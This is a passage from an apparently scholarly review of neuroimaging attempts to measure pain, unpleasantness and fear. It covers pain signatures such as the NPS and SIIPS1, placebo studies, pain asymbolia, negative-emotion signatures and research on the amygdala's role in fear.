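The NPS has a similar problem, because more painful heat is also harder to ignore. If its volunteers had rated how hard the heat was to ignore instead of how painful it was, the same method would probably have produced similar weights. Gessell and colleagues accept that the best practical response is a new experiment that separates the two properties, but they note that another overlooked property may always remain.

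Their second example is a decoder trained only on cats and dogs, which has to classify everything as one or the other. If it has learned that dogs are friendly and cats are aloof, it will confidently classify a friendly-looking teddy bear as a dog. A rabbit is more like a real pet than the teddy bear is, but it is as friendly as it is aloof, so the decoder can only guess. High confidence is therefore not a sign that a case resembles the training data. The NPS likewise scores any brain scan, even if the person was in a state that its developers never tested.

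Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, prove that a brain region can be useful to a decoder even if the stimulus has no effect on it. Suppose painful heat adds 2 to the activity of region A and nothing to that of region B, but region A's activity also rises and falls with a background rhythm that comes from region B.

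| Trial | Background | Region A | Region B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Painful heat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Region A has the same activity in both trials, so its activity alone can't distinguish them. Subtracting region B's activity removes the background and makes the difference obvious. The decoder would give region B a large negative weight, although region B doesn't respond to the heat. Some of the negative weights in the NPS could have arisen this way.

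A decoder can also leave out a region that produces pain. If heat activates region A, which then activates region C, activity in region C may add no information beyond what region A provides. The decoder could then give region C no weight, even if activity there made the heat hurt. A map of a signature's weights is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the brain produce pain, and damage to a heavily weighted region might lower the score without reducing the pain.

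A decoder can succeed even when it represents information in a different form from the brain. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which numbers were stored in binary, but a model based on their decimal digits could still decode them. The model worked because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) set a stricter standard, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if it serves to pass information about it to other brain regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. A pattern that predicts pain may not meet this standard. Suppose that pain makes people's hearts beat faster, and that a decoder relies on a region that monitors the heartbeat. The decoder might predict pain well in ordinary volunteers, but it would also give a high score to someone who had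 just run upstairs. A drug that slowed the heart would lower the score without relieving pain.

### When reverse inference is legitimate

A test can be useful without measuring the cause of a condition. Doctors use a raised temperature as evidence of infection, although it doesn't cause the infection. The heartbeat decoder would be useful too, as long as its error rates were known for the people it was used on. But the link between pain and heartbeat might not hold in a new group of people, and nobody would notice without another way to check for pain.

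Poldrack argues that reverse inference provides real information if researchers estimate how selective the activity is and take into account the prior probability of the mental process. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* likewise recommends that researchers estimate the probability of a mental process given the activity, and increase it where possible. Varoquaux and Poldrack argue that models that can predict behaviour in tasks they weren't trained on can support robust reverse inference. Yarkoni is more pessimistic about individual studies, because researchers rarely know the right prior and the choice of prior often affects the answer more than the brain data do. But he doesn't object to loose claims, such as that a region is associated with navigation.

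Other evidence can make the prior less arbitrary. Suppose a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient with a freshly broken leg has a 60% chance of being in pain, and that the likelihood ratios from the ex-partner comparison apply. A high score would raise the probability to 83%, and a low score would lower it to 24%, which is still far too high to justify withholding painkillers. For a patient with no injury and a prior of 1%, the same high score would raise the probability to only 3%. The doctor must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a sudden noise made the patient grimace and also raised the score, the two together are not much better evidence of pain than either alone.

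When doctors disagree about the prior probability of a mental state, researchers can report the likelihood ratio and let each doctor apply it to their own estimate. They should also say which alternatives the ratio compares that state with, and which group of people the ratio came from. The brain signature's error rates in an emulation are unknown, so researchers would have no likelihood ratio to report for one.

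## From the intensity of pain to suffering

Even a pain signature that gave a high score whenever someone was in pain, and at no other time, wouldn't measure suffering, because people can feel strong pain without minding it much, and they can be miserable without being in pain. Existing signatures are further limited because volunteers who rate one burn as more intense than another nearly always rate it as more unpleasant too. A model trained on such ratings has almost no information from which to learn the difference between intensity and unpleasantness. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate both after each painful stimulus, and the median participant's two ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

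### Changing unpleasantness with hypnosis

To separate a pain's unpleasantness from its intensity, researchers need to change the first without changing the second. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues did this with hypnosis. The review *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* reports that they worked with eight people who responded strongly to hypnosis. Under hypnosis, the volunteers heard suggestions that painful heat would feel either more or less unpleasant. The team measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. Unpleasantness ratings changed as suggested, while intensity ratings stayed about the same.

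*Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (Rainville, 1998) reports that painful heat raised blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex more when the volunteers expected it to be very unpleasant. Blood flow there also tracked the unpleasantness ratings after controlling for intensity. The response in the primary somatosensory cortex was slightly larger when the pain was less unpleasant, but not significantly so, and the insula showed no difference.

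In a companion experiment, the team used suggestions to change the intensity of the pain instead, and activity changed mainly in the primary somatosensory cortex. *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* calls the two results a "double dissociation". The ratings were less symmetrical than that term implies, because suggestions about intensity also changed unpleasantness. Rainville's explanation is that intensity contributes to unpleasantness, but unpleasantness can also change without a change in intensity.

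The experiment shows that unpleasantness can change while intensity doesn't. It is weaker evidence that the anterior cingulate cortex registers unpleasantness in particular, because a more unpleasant pain is also harder to ignore, and this region responds to almost anything that captures attention. The eight highly hypnotisable participants were also a small and unusual sample.

### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

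Some people with brain damage go much further than Rainville's volunteers. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula and nearby areas, patients say a pinprick hurts but make little effort to avoid it, and some smile or laugh. Many also do not react when someone shouts a threat or pretends to hit them.

After cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex or the fibres beside it, some patients say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Morphine can have a similar effect on some people's pain, and remifentanil, another opioid, had a similar effect on breathlessness. In *Pain and the Triple Network Model*, De Ridder, Vanneste and colleagues (2022) cite the effects of cingulotomy as evidence that the anterior cingulate helps to cause the emotional side of pain. But they note that the operation interferes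 with cognitive control as well as negative feelings, so a patient might complain less for reasons other than relief.

Philosophers disagree about what people with asymbolia have lost. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Nikola Grahek argued that ordinary pain has several components and that these patients keep only the sensory one. They can tell where a pinprick is and how strong it is, but it isn't unpleasant and gives them no urge to escape. If Grahek is right, a signature that tracked the sensory component would give a high score to an experience that wasn't bad.

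Colin Klein replied in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* that patients with asymbolia feel normal pain but have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. This would explain why they ignore threats as well as pinpricks, which is hard to account for if only their pain has changed. On Klein's view, the loss that spares these patients from suffering isn't part of their pain, so even a perfect marker of pain would not detect it.

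David Bain draws on both views in *Pains that Don't Hurt*. He agrees that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but argues that this alone can't explain their indifference to pain, since someone who stopped caring about an injured hand could still want an unpleasant feeling to end. Bain holds that a pain is unpleasant because it presents what is happening in the body as bad for the person. Patients who don't care about their bodies no longer experience the pinprick as bad, so the pain is no longer unpleasant. If he is right, a good marker of unpleasantness would be low in asymbolia, whereas on Klein's view it might still be high.

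The reported cases are too few to settle this, and the anatomy is confusing. The patient mentioned earlier, who had extensive insula damage, still reacted to pain, so such damage doesn't always cause asymbolia.

### A signature for what the stimulus leaves unexplained

Healthy people's pain also varies in ways that the stimulus doesn't explain. Suppose a volunteer receives two burns at 47°C and rates one at 4 and the other at 6, although the NPS gives both the same score. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues trained a second signature on such differences, called the stimulus intensity independent pain signature-1 (SIIPS1).

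The team used 6,740 single-trial scans of 137 people from four studies of heat pain. They removed the effects of temperature and the NPS response from each person's data, then fitted a model for each person to predict the remaining differences in pain ratings from the remaining brain activity. They combined the 137 models into one set of weights, giving more influence to those that predicted well.

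To test the signature, the researchers sorted each person's trials into four groups by leftover pain. In people left out of the training, scores and leftover ratings had an average correlation of 0.68. Single trials were much harder to predict. SIIPS1 and the NPS each explained some variation in ratings that the other did not. In the four training studies, this was about 10% for SIIPS1 and 9% for the NPS, and in two new studies with 46 people, it was 7% and 6%. Neither signature responded significantly when volunteers looked at pictures of other people in pain.

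Some of the positive weights are in the insula, cingulate cortex and thalamus, which the NPS also uses, but the two signatures' fine-grained patterns within these regions are unrelated. Other positive weights are in areas not known to receive signals of tissue damage, such as the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the nucleus accumbens and the parahippocampal cortex mostly lowers the score. Other research links these areas to value, motivation and memory for context.

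We shouldn't treat SIIPS1 as a measure of unpleasantness. The volunteers rated pain, and their ratings at a fixed temperature could have changed because of attention, mood, expectation, a more sensitive patch of skin, or a change in how they used the scale. SIIPS1 could reflect any of these. Its scores also rise with stronger heat, so it isn't fully independent of the stimulus.

### Placebos and expectations

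A placebo changes how much something hurts without changing the stimulus. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) pooled scans and ratings from 20 studies with 603 healthy people. Each study compared responses to the same painful stimulus with and without a treatment that people believed would relieve pain, most often an inert cream. The NPS responded to the pain in 95% of people. Placebo treatment significantly lowered pain ratings in 17 of the studies but the NPS response in only three. Even among people with above-median relief, the reduction in the NPS response was small.

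Two explanations could account for this gap. The placebo may have made the experience less bad by changing how the brain evaluates signals of tissue damage, in which case the NPS failed to detect a real reduction in suffering. Or people may have reported less pain because they thought they should, in which case the NPS was accurate and the ratings were not. The second explanation is serious because Zunhammer's team judged the ratings to be at high risk of bias.

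Other brain measures make it less likely that only the reports changed. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the whole brain in the same 603 people and found small reductions in pain-related activity across many areas.

Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues then ran the largest single imaging study of placebo pain relief. They gave 392 people the same cream under two descriptions, as an effective painkiller called "Prodicaine" and as a control cream with no effect. Before the scan, they secretly lowered the heat on the "Prodicaine" skin so that the cream seemed to work. During the scan, they applied the same temperatures to both areas of skin, but people rated the heat about 30% lower on the "Prodicaine" skin. The NPS response didn't change significantly, and the data favoured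 no effect over an effect by 23 to 1. The SIIPS1 response fell slightly.

The placebo cream also relieved pain from pressure, which the researchers had never paired with it. Again, SIIPS1 fell but the NPS did not. Activity in several areas linked to nociception, including parts of the thalamus and the dorsal posterior insula, rose while people felt less pain, so anyone relying on those measurements alone would have misjudged the placebo's effect.

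The fall in SIIPS1 is some evidence that the experience changed, but weaker evidence than it first appears. SIIPS1 was trained on ratings, so it may partly reflect how people decide what to report.

Expectations can have similar effects without a pretend treatment. Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception*, showed 45 people invented ratings of the coming heat, presented as those of ten earlier participants. These ratings were unrelated to the actual temperature. People's own ratings and SIIPS1 scores moved towards the invented average, but their NPS scores did not.

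### When the NPS did move

Psychological factors can affect the NPS response. Woo's team tested expectation in two studies, using cues that suggested the heat would hurt more or less. In the first, 17 people rated the same medium heat 5.1 on average after the high-pain cue and 3.4 after the low-pain cue. The NPS response was also higher after the high-pain cue, but it didn't statistically account for the difference in ratings. In the second study, with 29 people, the NPS response statistically accounted for part of the difference.

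Averages can also hide differences between people. In the "Prodicaine" study, people who got more relief tended to show a larger drop in the NPS, although the group average stayed the same. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in 409 people from 16 studies. The correlation between relief and the drop in the NPS was 0.19 when researchers had let people experience apparent relief beforehand, and 0.10 when they had only told people that the treatment worked. Both correlations are weak, and the difference would reach significance only in a one-sided test.

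The clearest exception is *Nature exposure induces analgesic effects by acting on nociception-related neural processing* (Steininger, White and colleagues, 2025), in which 49 people received painful electric shocks while they watched and listened to a natural, city or indoor scene. On a scale from 0 to 8, the natural scene lowered intensity ratings by about 0.3 and unpleasantness ratings by 0.7 to 0.8. The NPS response fell too, but SIIPS1 didn't change significantly compared with either of the other scenes.

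Each number in the table is the size of a change divided by a measure of its spread, so 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Comparison | Reduction in pain ratings | Reduction in the NPS | Reduction in SIIPS1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo and control, 20 studies (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager) | 0.66 | 0.08 | – |
| "Prodicaine" and control cream, heat | 0.53 | Not significant | 0.19 |
| "Prodicaine" and control cream, pressure | 0.34 | Not significant | 0.15 |
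| Natural and city scenes, shocks | 0.26 for intensity, 0.65 for unpleasantness | 0.47 | Not significant |

If the NPS measured intensity and SIIPS1 measured unpleasantness, the natural scene should have had its main effect on SIIPS1. Steininger and colleagues conclude that nature reduces nociceptive processing. Distraction could also explain the result, because the volunteers said the natural scene took their minds off the shocks, and the NPS may partly track how much a stimulus captures attention. Wager co-wrote all the placebo and expectation studies in this section but not the Vienna study, so more tests by independent groups would be useful.

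### Signatures of negative emotion

Another approach is to train a signature on unpleasant experiences that don't involve pain. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, showed people neutral and disturbing photographs and asked them to rate how negative they felt from 1 to 5. They trained a signature on 121 people using LASSO-PCR, the method that produced the NPS, and tested it on 61 others. In the test group, the correlation between predicted and reported emotion within each person averaged 0.92. In a forced-choice test, the signature correctly distinguished each person's most negative ratings from their least negative ones every time.

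The team then applied this signature and the NPS to scans of both emotion and pain, using a fixed cutoff for the accuracy figures.

| Test | Picture signature | NPS |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak negative emotion | 94% | 28% |
| Strong or weak pain | 61% | 82% |
| Emotion or pain | 93% | 89% |
| Average correlation with emotion ratings | 0.92 | −0.35 |
| Average correlation with pain ratings | 0.64 | 0.91 |

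The NPS did worse than chance on emotion because its score tended to fall as people felt worse. The picture signature's score tended to rise with pain ratings, but it was not significantly better than chance at separating strong from weak pain. Chang and colleagues describe it as unresponsive to pain, which slightly overstates the result. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared scans of 165 people in pain with both signatures. The scans resembled the picture signature only weakly, and the NPS about 12 times as strongly.

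The picture signature includes areas such as the amygdala, the front of the insula and the posterior cingulate cortex. It seems to track negative emotion in general, because its average response to each picture was closely related to how much sadness, anger, disgust and fear that picture caused in a separate group of people. But pictures that caused one of these emotions usually caused the others too, so the results don't distinguish between them. If a signature of "negative emotion" barely responds to a burn, it can't be a general measure of how bad an experience is.

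*Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect* (Čeko, Kragel and Woo, 2022) examines what different unpleasant experiences share. The researchers gave 55 healthy people painful heat, painful pressure, disturbing pictures and unpleasant sounds, each at four intensities, and showed them pleasant pictures for comparison. Participants rated all the unpleasant stimuli on the same scale. The researchers used partial least squares regression, which finds patterns of brain activity that rise and fall with several sets of ratings at once, to estimate one pattern of unpleasantness shared by all four types of stimulus and a separate pattern for each type.

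The common pattern was spread across the insula, the somatosensory cortex, areas near the midline and other regions. The specific patterns lay mostly in early sensory pathways. Predicting how bad an experience felt required both kinds of pattern, so the common pattern captures only part of the unpleasantness. In *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli*, Hayes and Northoff (2012) had already proposed a core network for unpleasant events, based on human brain scans and rodent studies.

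*Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain* (Panzel, Büchel and colleagues, 2026) later tested the common pattern in people who find ordinary sounds unusually unpleasant. In the study, 142 patients with chronic back pain and 51 people without it listened to the sound of a knife on glass. The patients rated the sound about one standard deviation more unpleasant. Their brains also expressed the common pattern more strongly, but this difference was only about a third as large. It was in the expected direction, but so small that the pattern would be a poor way to compare two people.

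### What should count as a false alarm

A marker of general unpleasantness would be closer to a marker of suffering than a pain signature is, because it would also cover breathlessness, nausea and fear. But it would have to pass different tests. Suppose researchers try a signature on 100 painful burns, 100 episodes of frightening breathlessness and 100 episodes of finger tapping, and it is positive for 90, 60 and 10 of them, respectively. As a test for pain, it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 65%, because 70 of the 200 painless episodes are false alarms. If it is used as a test for suffering, the same results give it a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, because the breathless episodes now count as cases it should detect.

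Conversely, a patient can feel pain without minding it. A high score would then correctly indicate pain but would be a false alarm if the test were for suffering.

A fair control for a suffering test would be an experience that is intense and hard to ignore but not bad, such as a thrilling film, loud music the person enjoys or hard exercise. The pleasant pictures in Čeko's experiment partly serve this purpose, but few people find a photograph as hard to ignore as a burn. Without stronger controls, a supposed marker of suffering could turn out to measure salience. De Ridder and colleagues describe a "suffering" pathway through the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula, but they say it overlaps with the brain's salience network, so activity there would be as ambiguous as activity in the pain matrix.

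Pain signatures would still be needed even with a general marker, because a doctor choosing between a painkiller and help with breathing needs to know what is wrong as well as how bad it is. The two could be useful together if researchers knew the error rates of both.

### Grief, dread and despair

Even a good marker of unpleasantness might miss some of the worst suffering, because researchers train such markers on brief events that they can repeat safely in a scanner. A disturbing photograph of a stranger is a poor substitute for the death of one's child. In the NPS studies, the experiment closest to grief used photos of an ex-partner, and the signature barely distinguished them from photos of a friend.

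The NPS is designed to give dread a low score. In a 2013 study, it distinguished painful heat from the anticipation of it in every volunteer. This is useful in a pain test, but it means that someone terrified of what is about to happen could score low. A fear signature might detect that terror better. Zhou, Wager and Becker (2021) found that the brain pattern for felt fear differs from the one for general negative emotion.

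Despair is even harder to measure, because it can last for months and may have no trigger. The signatures in this section measure how brain activity during an event differs from activity before it or between events. If someone is in despair for the whole scan, subtracting the baseline removes much of any activity that accompanies the despair.

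## Fear, threat responses and the amygdala

A person can be terrified without being in pain, so a test for suffering would also have to detect fear. Decades of experiments show that the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each side of the brain, helps animals and people detect danger and react to it. It is often called the brain's "fear centre", but scientists still disagree about whether it also produces the feeling of being afraid.

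### The threat circuit

Much of the evidence about this circuit comes from rats. A researcher plays a tone and then gives a rat a brief electric shock. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. This procedure is called threat conditioning, or "fear conditioning" in older papers.

Signals from the tone travel from the ear to the thalamus, and from there to the lateral amygdala by two routes, one direct and one through the cortex. The direct route is faster but carries only a crude version of the stimulus, with less detail than the route through the cortex. *Wired to Connect* quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux as saying that the fast route lets an animal start to respond before it knows what the stimulus is. Signals from the shock also reach the lateral amygdala. When the tone and shock coincide, the connections that carry the tone signals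 grow stronger, so the tone alone can later strongly activate the same neurons.

The lateral amygdala then activates the central amygdala, which sends signals to the brainstem and hypothalamus. Some of these signals trigger freezing, and others change heart rate, breathing and the release of stress hormones. *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (LeDoux and Pine, 2016) describes another path, which runs through the basal amygdala to the nucleus accumbens and controls actions such as avoidance. Parts of the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus regulate the circuit and help the rat stop freezing if the tone sounds repeatedly without a shock.

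People seem to have a similar circuit. *Interplay of Amygdala and Cingulate Plasticity in Emotional Fear* describes an fMRI study in which the amygdala became active when volunteers learned that a visual cue predicted a shock to the forearm. It also describes a patient with complete damage to both amygdalae who had great difficulty learning such links.

### One system or two

LeDoux and Pine argue that scientists have assumed, rather than shown, that this circuit also produces the feeling of fear. They propose two systems instead. One is mostly subcortical, includes the amygdala, and controls defensive behaviour and bodily changes largely without consciousness. The other consists of cortical networks that support attention and working memory. On this view, people feel afraid when the cortical networks combine information about a danger with signals from the body and the rest of the brain.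 The amygdala contributes to the feeling only indirectly, for example by making the heart race, which the cortex then interprets.

They base this partly on evidence that felt fear doesn't correlate well with behaviour or bodily arousal, and that people with amygdala damage can still feel fear and panic. They also think it explains why drugs that make rodents bolder have often done little for anxious patients, since the drug tests measure defensive behaviour and patients want to feel less anxious.

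The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held the opposite view. He knew that the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, were involved in defensive behaviour in rats. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* explains that he inferred from this that equivalent systems produce the experience of fear in both rats and humans. If he was right, a rat that freezes at the tone is probably afraid.

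Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, also defend a single system. They argue that a central fear generator produces the feeling, the bodily changes and the behaviour, although each response also depends on mechanisms of its own. *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*, a letter to the journal that published LeDoux and Pine's article, adds that ratings of fear and bodily responses rise and fall together as people learn and unlearn a threat. According to the letter, the amygdala is unlikely to be the only source of fear, but is part of a larger hub.

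A weak correlation between feelings and bodily responses can't settle this dispute, because a single system could also produce it. Suppose one system drives both fear ratings and sweating, each has a correlation of 0.65 with that system's activity, and everything else that affects them is independent. The correlation between ratings and sweating would then be only 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. One experiment on fear of animals, described below, found a correlation of 0.43.

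The correlation between felt fear and bodily arousal also depends on what people are afraid of. *Fear Related Psychophysiological Patterns are Situation and Individual Dependent* (2024) examined heart activity and sweating while people watched dozens of videos of spiders, heights and social encounters. This link varied with the situation and the person. In *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026), the skin's electrical response was closely associated with reported fear for pictures of heights, but not for pictures of venomous snakes.

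### What else activates the amygdala

Amygdala activity is weak evidence of fear because the amygdala also responds to unexpected events, cues that predict a reward, and other people's faces, and some of its neurons are active during pain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told the Martinos Center, in *It's all in the eyes*, that amygdala neurons more likely act as a "context-sensitive sentinel for learning threat and reward" than compute fear. She also said the amygdala helps direct attention to the whites of another person's widened eyes, which is useful in social life even when there is no danger.

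In the Neurosynth data that Yarkoni analysed, activity anywhere in the brain, including the amygdala, was only weak evidence that a study mentioned fear, with a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.6.

Amygdala activity can fall as fear rises. In the fMRI experiment *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, published in December 2025, volunteers saw a snake or a plant at different distances and rated their fear. They were more afraid when the snake was closer. Defence circuits in the brainstem became more active as fear increased, but the amygdala was more active when fear was decreasing. This may be because the amygdala helps to evaluate distant threats, while other regions become more important once a threat is near.

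### People without a working amygdala

The best-known evidence that people need the amygdala to feel fear comes from S.M., a woman whose rare genetic disorder, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed both of her amygdalae. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011), the researchers tried repeatedly to frighten her. S.M. had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders, but in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes, asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger one, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10.

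In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and startled one by poking him in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but said she was very excited. Ten frightening film clips caused her little or no fear, while other clips made her feel disgusted, angry, sad, happy or surprised.

For three months, S.M. also carried a small computer that prompted her to rate her emotions at three random times a day. In 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave the lowest score to "afraid", "scared" and "fearful". Attackers had previously threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence, but she remembered feeling upset and angry rather than afraid.

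Feinstein's team concluded that the amygdala is critical for triggering fear of external threats, but predicted that a threat from inside the body could still cause fear without it. Researchers at the University of Iowa tested this with S.M. and two other women with similar damage. Each took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a brief feeling of suffocation. *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (University of Iowa, 2013) reports that all three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. The three women gasped, tried to tear off their masks and said afterwards that the feeling was completely new to them.

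Before the test, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up in anticipation, but the three patients showed no such response. This suggests that the amygdala matters more for expecting danger than for feeling afraid once the body is short of air. The researchers also suggested that a healthy amygdala may hold panic back, but three patients are too few to establish that.

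Carbon dioxide affects several parts of the body and brain, so it was unclear which signals had caused the panic. To narrow this down, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, gave two of the same patients, a pair of identical twins, infusions of isoproterenol, a drug that resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain. It makes the heart pound and can cause breathlessness. Both twins became anxious and one had a full panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy women. The twin who didn't panic felt no breathlessness, although all the healthy women did.

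The drug also raised the twins' heart rates and changed their skin conductance about as much as it did in healthy people. But neither twin noticed changes in her heartbeat or breathing until the dose reached 2 micrograms, while most healthy people noticed them at 0.5 micrograms. The amygdala may therefore help people sense changes in their bodies, even though they can panic without it.

Mice seem to differ from people here. *Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* describes experiments in which carbon dioxide made the mouse amygdala more acidic, and an acid-sensing channel there caused the mice to freeze. John Wemmie, the senior author of the carbon dioxide study in people, had worked on this mechanism and expected the same pattern in people. Evidence from one species may therefore be a poor guide to what amygdala activity means in another.

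### Threats that people don't notice

Threats can activate the amygdala in people who don't report fear, which suggests that amygdala activity alone isn't enough to cause it. LeDoux and Pine cite many studies in which researchers showed a threatening picture for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covered it with another image, so that viewers didn't consciously see it. The amygdala and the body responded, but the viewers didn't report fear. The same happens in some people with blindsight, who can't consciously see part of their surroundings because of damage to the visual cortex but still respond to things there.

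Supporters of a single system could reply that a hidden picture is just a very weak threat. According to the letter criticising LeDoux and Pine, different fear responses may have different thresholds, so a weak signal might be enough to make someone sweat but not enough to make them feel afraid. A better test would compare seen and unseen threats that activate the amygdala equally.

Electrical stimulation avoids the problem of weak pictures. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau, 2019) discusses an earlier study in which doctors stimulated the amygdala in nine patients. Stronger currents produced stronger bodily responses across the group, but only one patient felt fear and anxiety, and in that patient the current may have spread to other regions. Stimulation produces unnatural activity,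 so the result can't rule out a role for the amygdala in ordinary fear. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any strong amygdala activity feels frightening.

### Reading fear from the whole brain

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, tried to use activity across the whole brain to predict how afraid people felt. In the scanner, 67 people looked at 80 photographs for six seconds each, imagined being in the situation shown, and rated their fear from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each person's scans at each rating level and trained a model that gives every voxel a weight, much as the NPS does.

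They tested the signature on people left out of its training, on 20 new people who did a similar task, and on 31 people from Taschereau-Dumouchel's study, who had looked at pictures of animals in a different scanner. They also trained a model that used only the amygdala. The table shows correlations between predicted and reported fear, which reflect differences between people as well as within them.

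| Group | Forced choice, strong or weak fear | Correlation, whole brain | Correlation, amygdala only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 67 people | 100% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 20 new people | 100% | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 31 people from the animal study | 87% | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The amygdala carried some information about felt fear, but far less than the whole brain. A model limited to the cortical areas that LeDoux's theory emphasises also did worse than the whole-brain signature. About 10,000 voxels picked at random from across the brain were enough for the best performance. This is evidence against treating either the amygdala or a single cortical network as a reliable measure of fear, but a region can help to predict fear without producing it.

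As with the NPS, averaging made the results look much better. In the original group, the average within-person correlation was 0.89 for averaged scans but 0.38 for single pictures. In the new group, the figures were 0.87 and 0.40.

To check whether the signature followed fear in particular, Zhou's team asked 120 other people to rate the pictures online for different emotions. The signature's average response to each picture correlated with ratings of fear at 0.77, arousal (how stirring a picture is, whether pleasant or not) at 0.66, disgust at 0.64 and sadness at 0.60. It did not correlate significantly with visual features such as clutter. The signature followed fear most closely, but other strong emotions could also raise its score. A harder test would use something thrilling but not frightening, as the haunted house was for S.M.

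Zhou and colleagues also applied the signature to two threat-conditioning experiments, in which one cue predicted a shock and another was safe. Its accuracy in telling the two cues apart was 57% for sounds and 62% for pictures, neither significantly better than chance. Another team's signature for conditioned threat told the pictures apart with 93% accuracy, but it didn't significantly predict fear ratings in any of the three groups in the table.

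Zhou's team concludes that felt fear and conditioned threat have separate patterns in the brain, which fits LeDoux and Pine's view. However, someone waiting for a shock may well be afraid, in which case the fear signature failed to detect their fear. The two signatures also came from different tasks with different stimuli, a limitation the team acknowledges.

Later work makes it more plausible that the signature does not detect dread. *A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* describes a model trained on the anxiety people feel while waiting for an uncertain threat. The model distinguished high from low anxiety with 94% accuracy, but distinguished high from low fear of pictures with only 79% accuracy. A low score on a signature for one of these kinds of fear is therefore weak evidence that the other is absent.

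### Reported fear and bodily arousal

Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues tested the two-system view more directly by training one model to predict reported fear and another to predict skin conductance from the same brain scans. They showed 31 participants 3,600 pictures of 30 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of object. The participants had rated their fear of each kind of animal before the scan, and 25 of them had usable skin conductance data.

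The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models reached about 0.85 on averaged scans and about 0.62 on single trials. In a new group of 12 people, both reached about 0.70 on averaged scans. When the researchers trained models on one region at a time, models of the amygdala and parts of the insula predicted skin conductance better than they predicted reported fear. The reverse was true for several parts of the prefrontal cortex.

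This supports the claim that amygdala activity is more closely related to bodily arousal than to felt fear. But people gave their ratings before the scan, so the ratings may have reflected what they believed about their fears rather than how they felt when each picture appeared. Visual areas also predicted the ratings better than they predicted skin conductance, perhaps because a model can learn which animals people tend to fear and then identify the animal in the picture. In Zhou's two new datasets, where people rated their fear during the scan, the model of reported fear performed much worse than it had on the original data.

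In the new group, the fear model didn't predict skin conductance, but the skin conductance model predicted reported fear better than chance. That would be hard to explain if the two systems were completely independent.

### Films and real situations

In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation* (Wang, Kragel and Satpute, 2024), 21 people watched video clips, each about 20 seconds long, of heights, spiders or social threats, and rated their fear after each one. According to Northeastern University, where Satpute works, each type of situation activated different brain areas. A brain signature trained on fear of spiders might therefore miss fear of heights.

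Zhou and Becker (2025), in *Understanding human brain function in real-world environments*, review evidence that the amygdala isn't engaged during prolonged, changing fear, and suggest that it may respond mainly when a possible threat first appears. They also report that signatures based only on brain activity can't effectively track the rise and fall of fear during horror films. To do so, models have to include how the connections between brain regions change from moment to moment.

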